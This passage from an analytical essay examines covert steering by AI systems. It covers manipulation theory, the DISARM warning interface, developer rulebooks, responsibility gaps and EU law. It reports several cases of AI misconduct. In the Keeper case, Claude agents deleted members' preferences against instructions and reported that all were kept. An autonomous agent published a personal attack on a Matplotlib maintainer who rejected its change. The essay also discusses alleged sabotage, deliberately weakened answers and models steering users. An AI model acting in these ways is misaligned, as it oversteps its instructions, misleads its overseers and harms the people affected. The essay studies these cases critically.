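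Google competes with Anthropic, which is another reason for caution. However, there is no evidence that Neon is biased against Claude, and the prompts alone could explain its verdicts. Anthropic has the same conflict of interest when it tests Gemini.

A fairer audit would remove the authors' names from the code and mix Claude's changes with changes by people and other models. The auditor would then ask Neon, without mentioning sabotage, to list every change that departs from the written instructions. If Neon flagged 34% of Claude's changes and 10% of the rest, the difference would be worth investigating. If it flagged about a third of both, the problem would probably lie with Neon or with the instructions.

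The answer to a leading question can still contain true claims. Neon pointed to a rule in Keeper's code, and engineers could check whether the rule was there and what it did. Neon also reported that Wappy's graphics chips had been idle 74% to 84% of the time while Claude agents checked for messages, which Wappy could measure. But finding a fault in the IQ software's code would not establish Neon's conclusion that Claude had "intentionally sabotaged" it.

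### Warnings during a conversation

Audits of this kind come too late for a customer who is about to move his savings. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests whether an interface can protect people during the conversation. DISARM stands for Disclosing Incentives and Strategies to Aid Resistance to Manipulation. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warns that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, replies that use a manipulative tactic carry a small tag for emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking a tag highlights the relevant phrase and shows the name of the tactic, how it may work on the user and the hidden aim it may serve. The user can also open a summary at any time to see what share of the replies used a tactic.

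The design came partly from interviews with 12 people who tried an earlier version. They rarely used a detailed panel that stayed beside the conversation, and some found it overwhelming, so the researchers kept the tags and replaced the panel with the summary.

In the main experiment, 488 people in the United States asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pushing them towards a harmful view, such as favouring risky decisions about money. About half of them had DISARM. Everyone rated the truth of a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, people without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's view, and people with it moved 3.3 points, which is 78% less. The difference of 12 points is about half the typical spread between individuals.

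This is a much better result than most warnings have achieved. The labels on sponsored e-books, for example, made no clear difference to what people chose. DISARM may have worked better because it identified the persuasive words. But the comparison group saw no warning, so the notice alone may have produced much of the effect. Some participants may also have changed their ratings less because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

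Users also trusted the chatbot's good intentions less with DISARM, rating their trust at 3.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.0 without it. DISARM had a smaller effect on whether they planned to follow the chatbot's advice. Even with the warnings on screen, users offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages. They challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%, and disputed what it told them far more often.

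In DISARM, the chatbot chose a tactic and a hidden aim before writing each reply, and the interface took its labels from that plan, so it did not have to detect anything. The researchers also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies independently and agreed only moderately, with scores of 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels matched theirs little better than chance, at 0.01 to 0.11, so the researchers gave up on that approach.

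A version for everyday use would need a reliable detector and would have to handle honest advisers, which the experiment did not include. If its detector wrongly flagged 5% of honest replies, someone who read twenty honest replies a day would get about one false warning among them. They might start to ignore the warnings or reject good advice because of them. A bank could avoid the detection problem by passing its chatbot's instructions and plans to the interface, but a bank that had ordered the steering would have little reason to do so.

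## Is covert steering wrong if it helps?

Suppose a cook asks his bank to lend him £20,000 to open a café, with his flat as security. The bank normally lends on those terms, since it can sell the flat if he stops paying. But its software predicts that the café will fail and that he will lose his home. The software moves his application to a slow queue instead of refusing it, and for ten weeks the bank's app shows it as "in progress". By then the landlord has let the premises to someone else, and the cook gives up the idea. The prediction was right, and with the loan he would have been bankrupt within two years.

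The bank's steering was covert because nobody told the cook about the slow queue or its purpose. It also saved his home. Interfering with an adult for his own good without his agreement is called paternalism, and philosophers disagree about when it is acceptable. If the bank did wrong, the wrong must lie in how it stopped him, or in its having that sort of power over him at all. Simply denying him the money can't be the wrong, because the bank could have refused him openly.

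### Influence behind his back

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence on a person's decisions, and that it harms the person even when they end up better off. In one of their examples, someone who loves martinis plans an evening of drinking, though he agrees he shouldn't. His friends know he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. He stays sober, which is the better decision by his own standards. His friends have still manipulated him, because he thinks he acted for his own reasons and doesn't know his friends arranged those reasons. If they had instead tempted him openly by waving a martini at him, he could have taken their aim into account.

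Susser and colleagues consider this a harm to autonomy, which involves being able to think a decision through and endorse one's reasons for it. The cook's decision to give up fits their account fairly well. They count an influence as hidden if it defeats assumptions people can normally rely on, and a customer who reads "in progress" assumes the bank is trying to reach a decision. The bank also singled him out, which in their view isn't necessary for manipulation but makes it more worrying. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, use the term "aggravating factor" for anything that makes manipulation more effective or its effects worse.

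The bank may still have been right on balance. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulating a kidnapper to save his victim might be justified. They insist only that manipulation harms autonomy and that the benefits have to outweigh that harm.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk points out an odd consequence of Susser and colleagues' definition. If an influence has to stay hidden to be manipulation, the cook could have prevented the manipulation by finding out about the queue, even though the bank would have behaved the same way. That seems to make the victim partly responsible for whether he is manipulated. Susser and colleagues have a reasonable answer. They mostly discuss manipulative practices, meaning strategies one should expect to result in manipulation, and the slow queue is one whether or not it works on the cook.

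Susser and colleagues have a harder time explaining manipulation that everyone can see. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She cancels the trip out of guilt, even though she may know exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues would say that she either couldn't resist, in which case he coerced her, or could have resisted and acted on a bad reason, but neither description seems quite right.

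Klenk therefore defines manipulation as trying to get someone to do, think or feel something by a method chosen without caring whether it will show them any reasons to. This definition covers people who mean well. The bank knew of an excellent reason for the cook not to borrow, but it chose the delay because it would stop him, and he learned nothing from it about why cafés fail.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, renames this attitude from carelessness to indifference, since manipulators may choose their methods very carefully. He also drops the requirement that somebody intend the influence. The influence only needs to have a function, such as a recommender's function of keeping people watching. On this view, the slow queue could be manipulative even if the software had learned to use it and nobody at the bank knew.

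An obvious objection is that, on this account, much of ordinary life counts as manipulation, including most selling. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. He suspects, for instance, that it is often permissible for parents to manipulate young children. His reply is consistent, but it means that calling the bank manipulative doesn't settle whether it acted wrongly.

The account is more useful for identifying what the bank could have done instead. It could have shown the cook its forecast, perhaps with the number of similar cafés that had closed within two years. He might have changed his mind, or he might have known something the forecast left out, such as a hospital about to open across the road. Klenk doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons to people at all, because most of them could not even grasp cause and effect. That doubt is less convincing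 now that a language model can set out the case against a loan quite clearly. But a model trained on customers' approval might still choose its words for their effect on the customer.

### When there is no choice to influence

Now suppose that the bank lowers the cook's credit card limit from £3,000 to £1,500 because its software predicts that he would otherwise run up debts he can't repay. Again the prediction is right, and again the bank doesn't tell him. The lower limit stops him from borrowing the extra £1,500 whatever he decides, without anyone trying to change his mind.

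Theories of manipulation don't fit this case well. Susser and colleagues note that manipulators often change a person's options to interfere with his decisions. That covers the delayed loan, because the delay led the cook to give up, but it doesn't cover a limit that works without any decision on his part. Klenk's definition requires the manipulator to aim for the person to do, think or feel something. One could say that the bank wants the cook to spend less, and Klenk allows that his definition may be broad enough to include coercion. But on that reading, locking a door to keep a burglar out would also count as manipulating him.

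The cook's more direct complaint is that the bank can do this to him whenever it likes. The philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner revived an idea of freedom, called republican after the Roman republic, that captures this complaint. On this view, a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in his choices, even if they never use it. A slave whose master is kind or lazy may live much as he pleases, but only as long as the master allows it. Pettit compares this to a horse that goes where it wants because the rider has left the reins slack.

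Republican philosophers call such power domination, and most theorists agree that it is a serious wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018). On this view, the bank's good intentions and accurate forecast don't matter, because it can still slow any application or cut any limit for reasons of its own, and the cook can't find out, object or appeal. The bank had this power over him before using it, and has the same power over customers it has always treated well. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea to AI more widely, arguing that the adoption of AI already subjects users to arbitrary and unaccountable power.

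Two refusals with the same result can differ a good deal on this view. Suppose the bank turns the cook down in writing, under published rules, and an independent body can overturn the decision. He still doesn't get his café, but he can now make the bank justify its decision. For Pettit, people's freedom depends on whether they can control the power they are subject to, so not all interference makes them unfree.

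Critics worry that this makes domination too common to be worth complaining about, since almost anyone could interfere with almost anyone else if enough people joined in. The students in a lecture hall could drive out the professor, for example, but it would be strange to say that they dominate her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by Frank Lovett, who counts a group as dominating someone only if its members are already organised or could readily act together. Students normally don't meet that condition, but the diners and staff of an expensive restaurant do, because they would quickly combine to remove a homeless man who came in to use the toilet.

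A bank doesn't need such coordination, since it already has the software and the authority. It has even more power over the cook if other lenders buy their scores from the same supplier, because he then has no other lender to turn to.

It is less clear who dominates him if the software learned to use the slow queue by itself. Pettit and Lovett hold that only agents, whether individuals or organised groups, can dominate people. Others think that systems can too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an algorithm sets warehouse workers' workloads and paid hours, and the workers usually can't contest its decisions. Republicans like Pettit would say that the company dominates the workers through the algorithm. The disagreement affects whom the workers can blame, but on either view they are subject to a power they can't check.

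### Who should have such power

Giving the cook a right of appeal would limit the bank's power over him, but might still let the bank decide which risks its customers may take. Maas (2025) argues in *Freedom in the Digital Age* that designing technology for non-domination also requires considering the regulation and political economy around AI systems.

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar focus on this wider question in a 2021 article on "automated influence", their term for using AI to analyse people's data and target them with attempts to change their behaviour. They separate interactional complaints, which concern what someone did to a particular person, from structural ones, which concern how a practice distributes power, knowledge and resources across a society. They found many of the interactional complaints about targeted advertising weaker than its critics suppose, because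 a typical advertisement is unlikely to change anyone's mind and the purchase is usually minor.

Benn and Lazar use the term "stochastic manipulation" for moving a whole group through such small chances, which may be enough to decide an election. They think the wrong to each individual is fairly slight, and that the main objection is that a few people hold so much power over everyone else.

They argue that manipulation is more serious the more likely it is to succeed and the worse the option the person ends up with. The cook's case is mixed by these criteria, because the delay was very likely to succeed but left him better off. Someone who considered only the cook might well excuse the bank.

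A broader question is whether a bank should decide, for all its customers, who may risk ruin. Opening a café that will probably fail may seem a stupid gamble to one person and worth trying once in a lifetime to another. Societies do limit the financial risks people can take, but usually through rules that people can read, argue about and vote to change, whereas the bank would be making a similar decision in private.

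The structural view also shows how big an assumption it is that the software is right. A bank adopts a rule for many applications rather than making a single decision like this one. Suppose the rule slows 1,000 applications a year, and 700 of those applicants would have been ruined. The other 300 would have done well, and they could lose a lot, since a loan can raise a small-business owner's income for years.

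If the bank refused all 1,000 openly, some of the 300 would protest, and others would borrow elsewhere and prove the bank wrong. Applicants who give up during a long delay do neither. Their cafés never open, so the bank's records contain no sign that the software misjudged them. The bank could go on believing its forecasts were nearly perfect.

This view can seem to overlook the cook, who would say that the bank wronged him personally. If voters approved slow queues in a referendum, the bank's power would be more legitimate, but the bank would still be misleading him. Benn and Lazar can reply that structural complaints add to individual ones and don't replace them. They have more difficulty with the remedy. Taking power away from companies usually means giving it to someone else, and they find governments with the same access to people's data even less attractive. They end by calling for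 new forms of collective self-government, without claiming to know what these would be.

The accounts about power best explain what is wrong with the hidden credit limit. The same complaint applies to the delayed loan, along with a second one, because the bank also relied on the cook misunderstanding his situation.

### The defence from welfare

A defender of the bank could admit all this and ask whether these objections are worth losing a home over. Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised nudging, argue that influence is often unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so it may as well choose the food that leaves customers better off by their own standards. A bank likewise has to process applications in some order and at some speed.

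Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that unavoidable influence doesn't justify deliberate control. The cook is unlucky if his application is slow because half the staff are ill, but if the bank slows it so that he will give up, the bank substitutes its judgement for his. Hausman and Welch accept that some nudges are justified, but think that systematically exploiting the flaws in people's decision-making threatens their control over their own choices, even when every option stays open.

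The slow queue would not count as a nudge, because a nudge has to be easy to avoid. The defence therefore has to rest on the result, which was good. But an open refusal would also have kept this bank's money out of the café. The only effect of the secrecy was that the cook kept waiting instead of trying another lender, because he had a false belief about what the bank was doing.

That extra wait could be very valuable if the next lender on his list was a loan shark. A defender can say that a home matters far more than ten weeks of ignorance, and it would be dogmatic to insist that no benefit could be large enough. Most people would lie to stop a friend in a crisis from doing something irreversible. It is harder to justify misleading a competent adult who has a business plan before anyone has tried telling him the truth.

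The benefit may not last either. The cook hasn't learned why the café would fail, and he could apply again to a lender with worse software. An explanation might have protected him for longer, though he might also have ignored it.

The case would be different if the cook had agreed in advance. Some gamblers ask casinos to turn them away, knowing they will want to get in later. If the cook had asked the bank to slow down any loan it thought would ruin him, the same ten-week delay would have carried out his own decision. A bank that believes its customers want this sort of protection could offer it and see how many accept.

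### Whether the bank could defend it openly

Thaler and Sunstein propose a safeguard, the publicity principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. It bars a government from adopting a policy that it could not or would not defend publicly to its citizens. The same test can apply to a company and its customers.

The bank could probably defend its aim, since few people want to see anyone lose their home. Its method would be harder to defend. If the bank announced that "in progress" sometimes means it hopes the applicant will give up, everyone with a slow application would become suspicious, many would call or go elsewhere, and the delay would no longer work as the bank intended.

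By contrast, banks say openly that they monitor accounts for fraud, but they don't tell each customer when they are checking their account. The checks still work, and most customers approve of them. The publicity test therefore allows a bank to keep individual checks secret as long as it can be open about the policy.

The test is easy to pass if the bank only has to imagine defending itself, because managers who believe they are helping will also believe that customers would agree. Having to publish the policy is much more demanding. Even a published policy may be popular and unjust, for example if customers are happy for the bank to hold back people with criminal records. Luc Bovens, in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), sets a stricter requirement that a watchful person should be able to spot each instance. The cook couldn't have done so, because a deliberate delay looks the same as an ordinary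 one in the app.

Bovens also suspected that nudges work best when people are unaware of them. If he were right, defenders of secrecy would have a decent excuse, because telling people would deprive them of the benefit. Researchers have tested this mainly with defaults, the options people get if they do nothing.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about the care they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. The form's default was either to prolong life or to keep the patient comfortable. The researchers told some participants about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default still influenced choices in both groups.

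In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, the economist Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) paid participants real money and let them give part of it to climate protection. A default amount raised the average contribution. Telling participants that the default might influence them, what it was for, or both made no significant difference. Kroese, Marchiori and de Ridder (2016), in *Nudging Healthy Food Choices*, moved healthier snacks next to the till in shops at a Dutch railway station. The shops sold more of them whether or not a sign explained why they were there.

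These results are encouraging, but the choices were hypothetical or low-stakes, and most people don't object to healthy snacks or protecting the climate. Disclosure may weaken an influence more when it works against the person. DISARM's warnings greatly weakened such an influence, though the labels on sponsored e-books made no clear difference.

If a nudge works just as well when people know about it, there is little reason to hide it, and a company that hides it anyway may be trying to avoid complaints. If disclosure would ruin the effect, the nudge depends on people not knowing, which is what they would object to. The cook's slow queue seems to be of this second kind. But a lower credit limit would restrict his borrowing just as much if the bank wrote to him about it, so the bank can't claim that telling him would undermine the protection.

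### What developers ask of their models

Two leading AI developers have published rules about how their models may influence people. In January 2026, Anthropic released a constitution for Claude that describes the character and conduct it wants the model to have, and it uses the document in training. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

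In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reason. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, it should treat that as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. This is close to the publicity test, but it applies to each attempt at influence, not only to a general policy. Anthropic also rules out white lies and false impressions created through technically true statements. Claude would break that rule if it wrote to the cook that his application was "in progress" while knowing why it was slow, even though the delay helped him.

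In the document, Anthropic tells Claude not to pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best, but five months later Anthropic's own hidden safeguards in Fable 5 produced answers of that kind.

OpenAI puts more weight on whose goal the influence serves. Under the 2025 editions of the Model Spec, a model must not steer users to pursue its own agenda, whether by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts or stressing some views over others. If a bank told the model to keep the cook waiting, the model would not be pursuing its own agenda, so that rule might not protect him. A separate rule probably would, because by default a model should not mislead users by withholding information that would materially change their decisions. OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted exclusion or manipulation, and "exclusion" could cover a person whose circumstances a model changes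 without trying to persuade him.

Both developers let businesses keep their instructions confidential and limit what a model will discuss. Anthropic adds that a business may restrict Claude's help but may not turn Claude against its users. It also says Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. The cook might have found it a useful hint to hear that the bank's assistant could not discuss the timing of his loan.

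Written rules are weak evidence of how a model will behave. OpenAI's GPT-4o pushed people towards bad financial decisions when researchers instructed it to, although the company had published its first Model Spec in 2024. The rules mostly cover what a model tells the people it talks to, and are much less specific about a model that sorts applications into fast and slow queues without talking to the applicants. Anthropic asks Claude to consider the interests of people it isn't working for, but a bank could tell Claude, truthfully in this case, that the slow queue was for the cook's own good. If the bank used an ordinary credit-scoring model to lower his card limit, neither company's rules would apply.

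## Who is morally responsible

If a manager told the bank's software to keep the cook waiting, the cook can blame the manager. But suppose the software learned to do it in training, because applicants who give up never default on a loan. Nobody at the bank asked for the delay, the firm that built the software had never heard of the cook, and the clerk handling his file saw the same "in progress" status that he did. The cook has still lost ten weeks and a café, but it isn't obvious that anyone is to blame.

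### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that someone can be blamed only if she had enough control over what happened and knew, or could have found out, what she was doing. AI seems to undermine both conditions because the systems that perform best tend to be the hardest to control and understand, as Kiener notes in *AI and Responsibility*. But ignorance excuses people only if it isn't their own fault. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message can't defend himself by saying he didn't see her.

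A deployer that orders steering meets both conditions, and so does a developer that deliberately builds it in. The dating-app studio wrote down what it wanted its personas to do, so it is easy to blame.

Learned steering gives everyone involved a partial excuse. The developer controlled the training, but may not have known the model would behave this way at a bank. The bank could switch the software off, but sees no reason to while fewer borrowers are defaulting. The clerk could ask about a slow application, but one slow application looks normal. Few customers will complain about a delay they don't know is deliberate, so the bank may never learn that anything is wrong.

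Small interventions also make it hard to say who caused a particular outcome. The software that marked down the job seeker with 50 applications changed the outcome for about one in twelve such people, and nobody could tell which ones. But people can deserve blame for imposing a risk even when nobody can trace the harm. Most of us blame a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone, though less than we blame one who kills someone.

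### Whether learning systems leave a gap

Some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame for what a learning system does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias pointed out that people traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for it, which is fair as long as the maker or operator can predict what it will do. He argued that a machine that learns can behave in ways they can't predict even in principle, and that blaming them would then be unfair. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

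The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose a weapon that picks its own targets kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could do something like this, and the commander didn't choose the target. Punishing the machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

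Both arguments depend on what people have to foresee. A dog's owner can't predict whom it will bite, but he knows that dogs bite and can keep it on a lead. Likewise, a company that trains a chatbot on customers' approval can't foresee which customers it will manipulate. But after GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 and the experiments with simulated users, the company can hardly say that manipulation never occurred to it. Matthias's excuse gets weaker as such evidence accumulates, but audits still miss a lot, so a developer that looked hard for steering and found none may be blameless.

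Most of today's language models also differ from a machine that keeps changing itself in use, because their internal numbers stay the same until the developer trains a new version. The text that agents write for themselves and each other does change during a long task, but people can read it if someone saves it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), think Matthias described only one of several problems. They call his the culpability gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain decisions they made with AI. The clerk, for example, couldn't tell the cook why his loan was slow, even if he wanted to. A public accountability gap is similar but concerns what public bodies owe citizens. The last, the active responsibility gap, arises before any harm, when those who build or use a system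 don't recognise a duty to prevent it or can't act on one.

This division is useful because the remedies differ. Better records might let the clerk give the cook an explanation without making anyone culpable. Training the bank's staff to look for learned steering would help future customers but wouldn't give the cook an explanation. If investigators found a manager who had known about the queue for months, that would close the culpability gap without making the software easier to understand.

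Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea that new technology leaves a gap in responsibility. He treats responsibility as a flexible practice that people can adapt to new technology and even apply to the machines themselves. Attributing an action to someone, demanding an answer and imposing a sanction are separate parts of that practice, and one can be appropriate when another isn't. This seems right about the bank, which owes the cook an answer whether or not it deserves punishment. It is less convincing about the software. The bank can correct the software, but that doesn't give the cook anyone who understands what they did to him and regrets it.

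Kiener also denies that there is a gap, but for a different reason. He argues that AI produces "responsibility abundance", with many people responsible for the same harm, and that the difficulty is dealing with all of them. On this view, the bank, the developer and perhaps the clerk each owe the cook something, and none can avoid responsibility by blaming the others. But the cook still needs to know whom to approach and how much each owes.

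Another reply is that people can take on responsibility even when they aren't to blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of him if he felt no worse about it than a bystander would. A bank has a stronger reason than the driver to accept responsibility, because it chose to use software it didn't fully understand and profits from doing so.

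*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes that those involved in using opaque medical AI voluntarily share responsibility for its errors, including errors for which nobody is strictly blameworthy. The weakness of a voluntary arrangement is that after a serious error, everyone has a reason to let others take responsibility. The proposal would work better if the parties agreed on their shares before using the system.

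### Many hands and the nearest person

Organisations had trouble assigning blame long before AI. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson thought that officials should still answer for what they personally did and failed to do, and that blame shouldn't automatically fall on the person at the top.

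Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. Her examples included the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software faults, missing safety hardware and poor responses to early reports all contributed, and these involved different people. Nissenbaum also warned that treating bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer let people avoid answering for their own work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to give the account people expect when something goes wrong.

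People may still blame someone, but not necessarily the right person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish found that blame tends to fall on the human operator closest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators who had misread the situation.

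Elish worked from case histories, which can't show how often this happens. The same pattern could easily arise in hiring. An employer may say that a recruiter makes every final decision, although she has about a minute for each CV and sees the software's ranking first. If the ranking turns out to be biased, the rejections will carry her name, even though the people who chose the software and set her workload had far more control over the outcome.

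### Who could have done what at Keeper

The Keeper case involved many contributors of this kind, some of them software. What follows assumes that Kozloski's timeline is accurate, though independent researchers have not yet confirmed it.

Anthropic trained the model but had no way to know what Keeper's members wanted in a partner. It could have known that its agents sometimes keep following rules they made up, since it had seen this in several models and in its own work. Its spokesman didn't say when it first noticed. If Anthropic knew before October and gave customers no clear warning, it deserves some blame. If it found out only later, its main obligation is to fix the fault. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that the company is working on a fix for future models.

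Keeper had the most control. It decided to ship about a million lines of code a week without having a person read all of them. These changes affected whom people would meet, so they needed more care than a change to the colour of a button, for which skipping that review might be reasonable. The company could have compared what members had written with what the software used, without reading any code. According to Freedom Bunker, Claude noted on 19 November that one in seven sampled members had no usable preferences about looks left. Eleven minutes earlier, it had drafted the message saying that all preferences were in.

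The engineer who worked with Claude received contradictory messages about the preferences on the same day and could have asked which was true. But if he was supervising agents that wrote code faster than anyone could read it, the contradiction was easy to miss. He deserves less blame than whoever chose this way of working, unless he had the time and authority to stop the change.

Some critics thought that Keeper's staff had ignored a request for permission because, according to a line in the logs, a block would stay "unless you say yes". Kozloski replied that the line was about a different question and that Claude's stated default was to keep what members had written. If he is right, the staff had no reason to think that silence would delete anything, but if the critics are right, the staff passed up a chance to prevent the problem.

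The automated reviewer that read every line can't be at fault in any useful sense, but the people who set it up can, because they decided what it would check and what would happen if it found a problem. Claude's own review agent concluded that a human should decide about the preferences, but the agent fixing the code deleted them anyway. The warning was correct but failed because nothing forced that agent to wait for a person's answer.

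Whether Claude is to blame depends on what blame requires. It had the instructions and could have kept the preferences while raising its concern. If an employee had done what Claude did, people would call it insubordination, or worse. Verdicchio and Perin (2022) argue in *When Doctors and AI Interact* that only humans are moral agents, because AI systems lack autonomy and sentience. Even if their sentience is uncertain, the culprit is hard to identify. Several agents made the rule, extended it and applied it, and by Kozloski's account another adopted it for a new task on 20 November. It isn't clear that any single "Claude" knew what all of them were doing.

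Freedom Bunker reports that one line in the review summary mentioned the dropped preferences. This changes the verdict on Keeper more than on anyone else, because a company that received the information and didn't read it has a much weaker excuse than one that was never told and could say its agents had misled it. The line doesn't excuse Claude's contradictory reports or remove Anthropic's obligation to fix what caused them.

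How much the line affects the engineer's blame depends on how many summaries he had to read. If the average change ran to 500 lines of code, a million lines a week would mean 2,000 summaries, and he could understandably miss one line among them. More of the blame would then fall on whoever set that pace. The line makes no difference to what Keeper owes its members, because they never saw it.

### An agent with an unknown operator

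Everyone at Keeper knew who was running the agents, but Scott Shambaugh did not know who was running the one he encountered in February 2026. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python. The agent, using an account called crabby-rathbun, proposed a small change to make the code faster, and Shambaugh turned it down. Willison (2026) recounts that the account then replied with a link to a blog post attacking him.

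The account belonged to "MJ Rathbun", an AI agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets an agent work for long periods without supervision. The agent had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions, built a story that he was a hypocrite and accused him of selfishness, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. The attack was public, so it wasn't covert steering, but it was an attempt to change Shambaugh's behaviour. At first, the agent kept running and no one claimed it, so he had nobody to hold responsible.

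The operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports. Shambaugh could not verify the person's account. He found a few clues to where the operator lived, but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

Shambaugh published the operator's explanation in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator called the project a social experiment. The agent was supposed to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, with very little supervision. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually gave replies like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it, but didn't explain why the agent ran for another six days.

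The file that defined the agent's personality contained a description of it as a "scientific programming God" and instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line about standing down had been added, so it is unclear how much of the agent's combative personality came from the operator. Shambaugh, the target of the attack, estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had written the post or prompted it by hand.

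A person is to blame in all three cases. If the operator ordered the attack, they are to blame for malice. If the agent acted alone, the operator is to blame for giving it a public blog and telling it not to ask before responding to people. As Matthias would say, the operator couldn't have predicted this particular post, but they could have asked to see posts before publication. Leaving the agent running afterwards is even harder to excuse, because by then the operator knew what it could do.

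The developers of the underlying models have a better excuse than Anthropic has in the Keeper case. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The developers could still have trained their models to refuse to write personal attacks of this kind.

Shambaugh had no one who would answer to him. The legal scholar John Danaher calls this an accountability gap, where nobody can give a public account of the harm, according to a review in Jotwell. The gap here had little to do with how the model worked. The agent published an apology within days, but the attack stayed online, so the apology repaired little. After Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, its account went inactive on GitHub, the site that hosts Matplotlib's code, but he had no way to make the operator do anything more.

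### Duties that don't depend on blame

It may take months to decide who is to blame for covert steering, and the answer may be nobody. The duties to explain, repair and prevent can't wait that long, but they can be divided among those able to carry them out. A landlord, for example, has to repair a burst pipe in a rented flat whether or not he did anything wrong, because he owns the pipes and can get at them.

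| | Explain | Repair | Prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publish known faults in the model and any limits built into it | Correct the fault and tell customers how to find its effects | Test for steering in realistic tasks before release |
| Deployer | Tell affected people what the system did to them | Undo the change and reconsider past decisions | Keep logs, compare results with instructions, and make agents wait when a decision needs a person |
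| Staff | Pass on contradictory or strange results | Help to find the people affected | Hold back changes to people's treatment until someone has read them |

The deployer has the most to do because it usually knows who the affected people are and what it promised them. Kozloski said that Keeper was restoring the lost preferences, which was right even if every mistake was Claude's. But restoring them helps only with future matches. Unless Keeper tells them, members can't know that the app chose some of their earlier matches without those preferences.

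An explanation is worth more if somebody else can check it. Guillaume Verdon, a technology entrepreneur, responded to Anthropic's denial by asking for third-party tests or audits, since the company had secretly limited its model before. Soha reports that Breunig thinks Anthropic has lost the trust of people working on advanced AI. The company also made its explanation harder to follow by leaving the original Fable 5 system card online with no note of what had changed. People were still circulating the card in November as evidence of current policy.

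A company might use these duties as an easy way to avoid blame. It could apologise, restore a setting and go on shipping code that nobody reads. Making a repair therefore shouldn't end the search for whoever was careless. A company also shouldn't have to admit fault before it tells people what happened, because it would then have a reason to keep quiet until others had proved it was at fault.

Staff can meet their share of the responsibility only if the deployer gives them the time and authority to do so. Keeper's engineer could reasonably have been given a duty to hold back the change if the company had marked it as affecting members and let it wait until he had read it. If he had to approve it along with thousands of others that week, the duty would mainly have made him someone to blame.

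## What the law requires and what it misses

A bank may have a moral duty to give a borrower an explanation but no legal duty to do so. If she suspects that the bank's software has steered her, she will want to know whether that was legal, whether the bank had to tell her, whether she can get the reasons, and whether she can get her money back. The law in both Europe and the United States protects her better if the software misled her than if it changed her circumstances without her noticing.

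### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since 2 February 2025, comes closest to a ban on covert steering. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover. The fine goes to the state, so the affected person gets nothing from it.

Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulation, which has several elements:

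- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses a subliminal technique, which works below a person's awareness, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one.
- The technique aims to distort someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
- She takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
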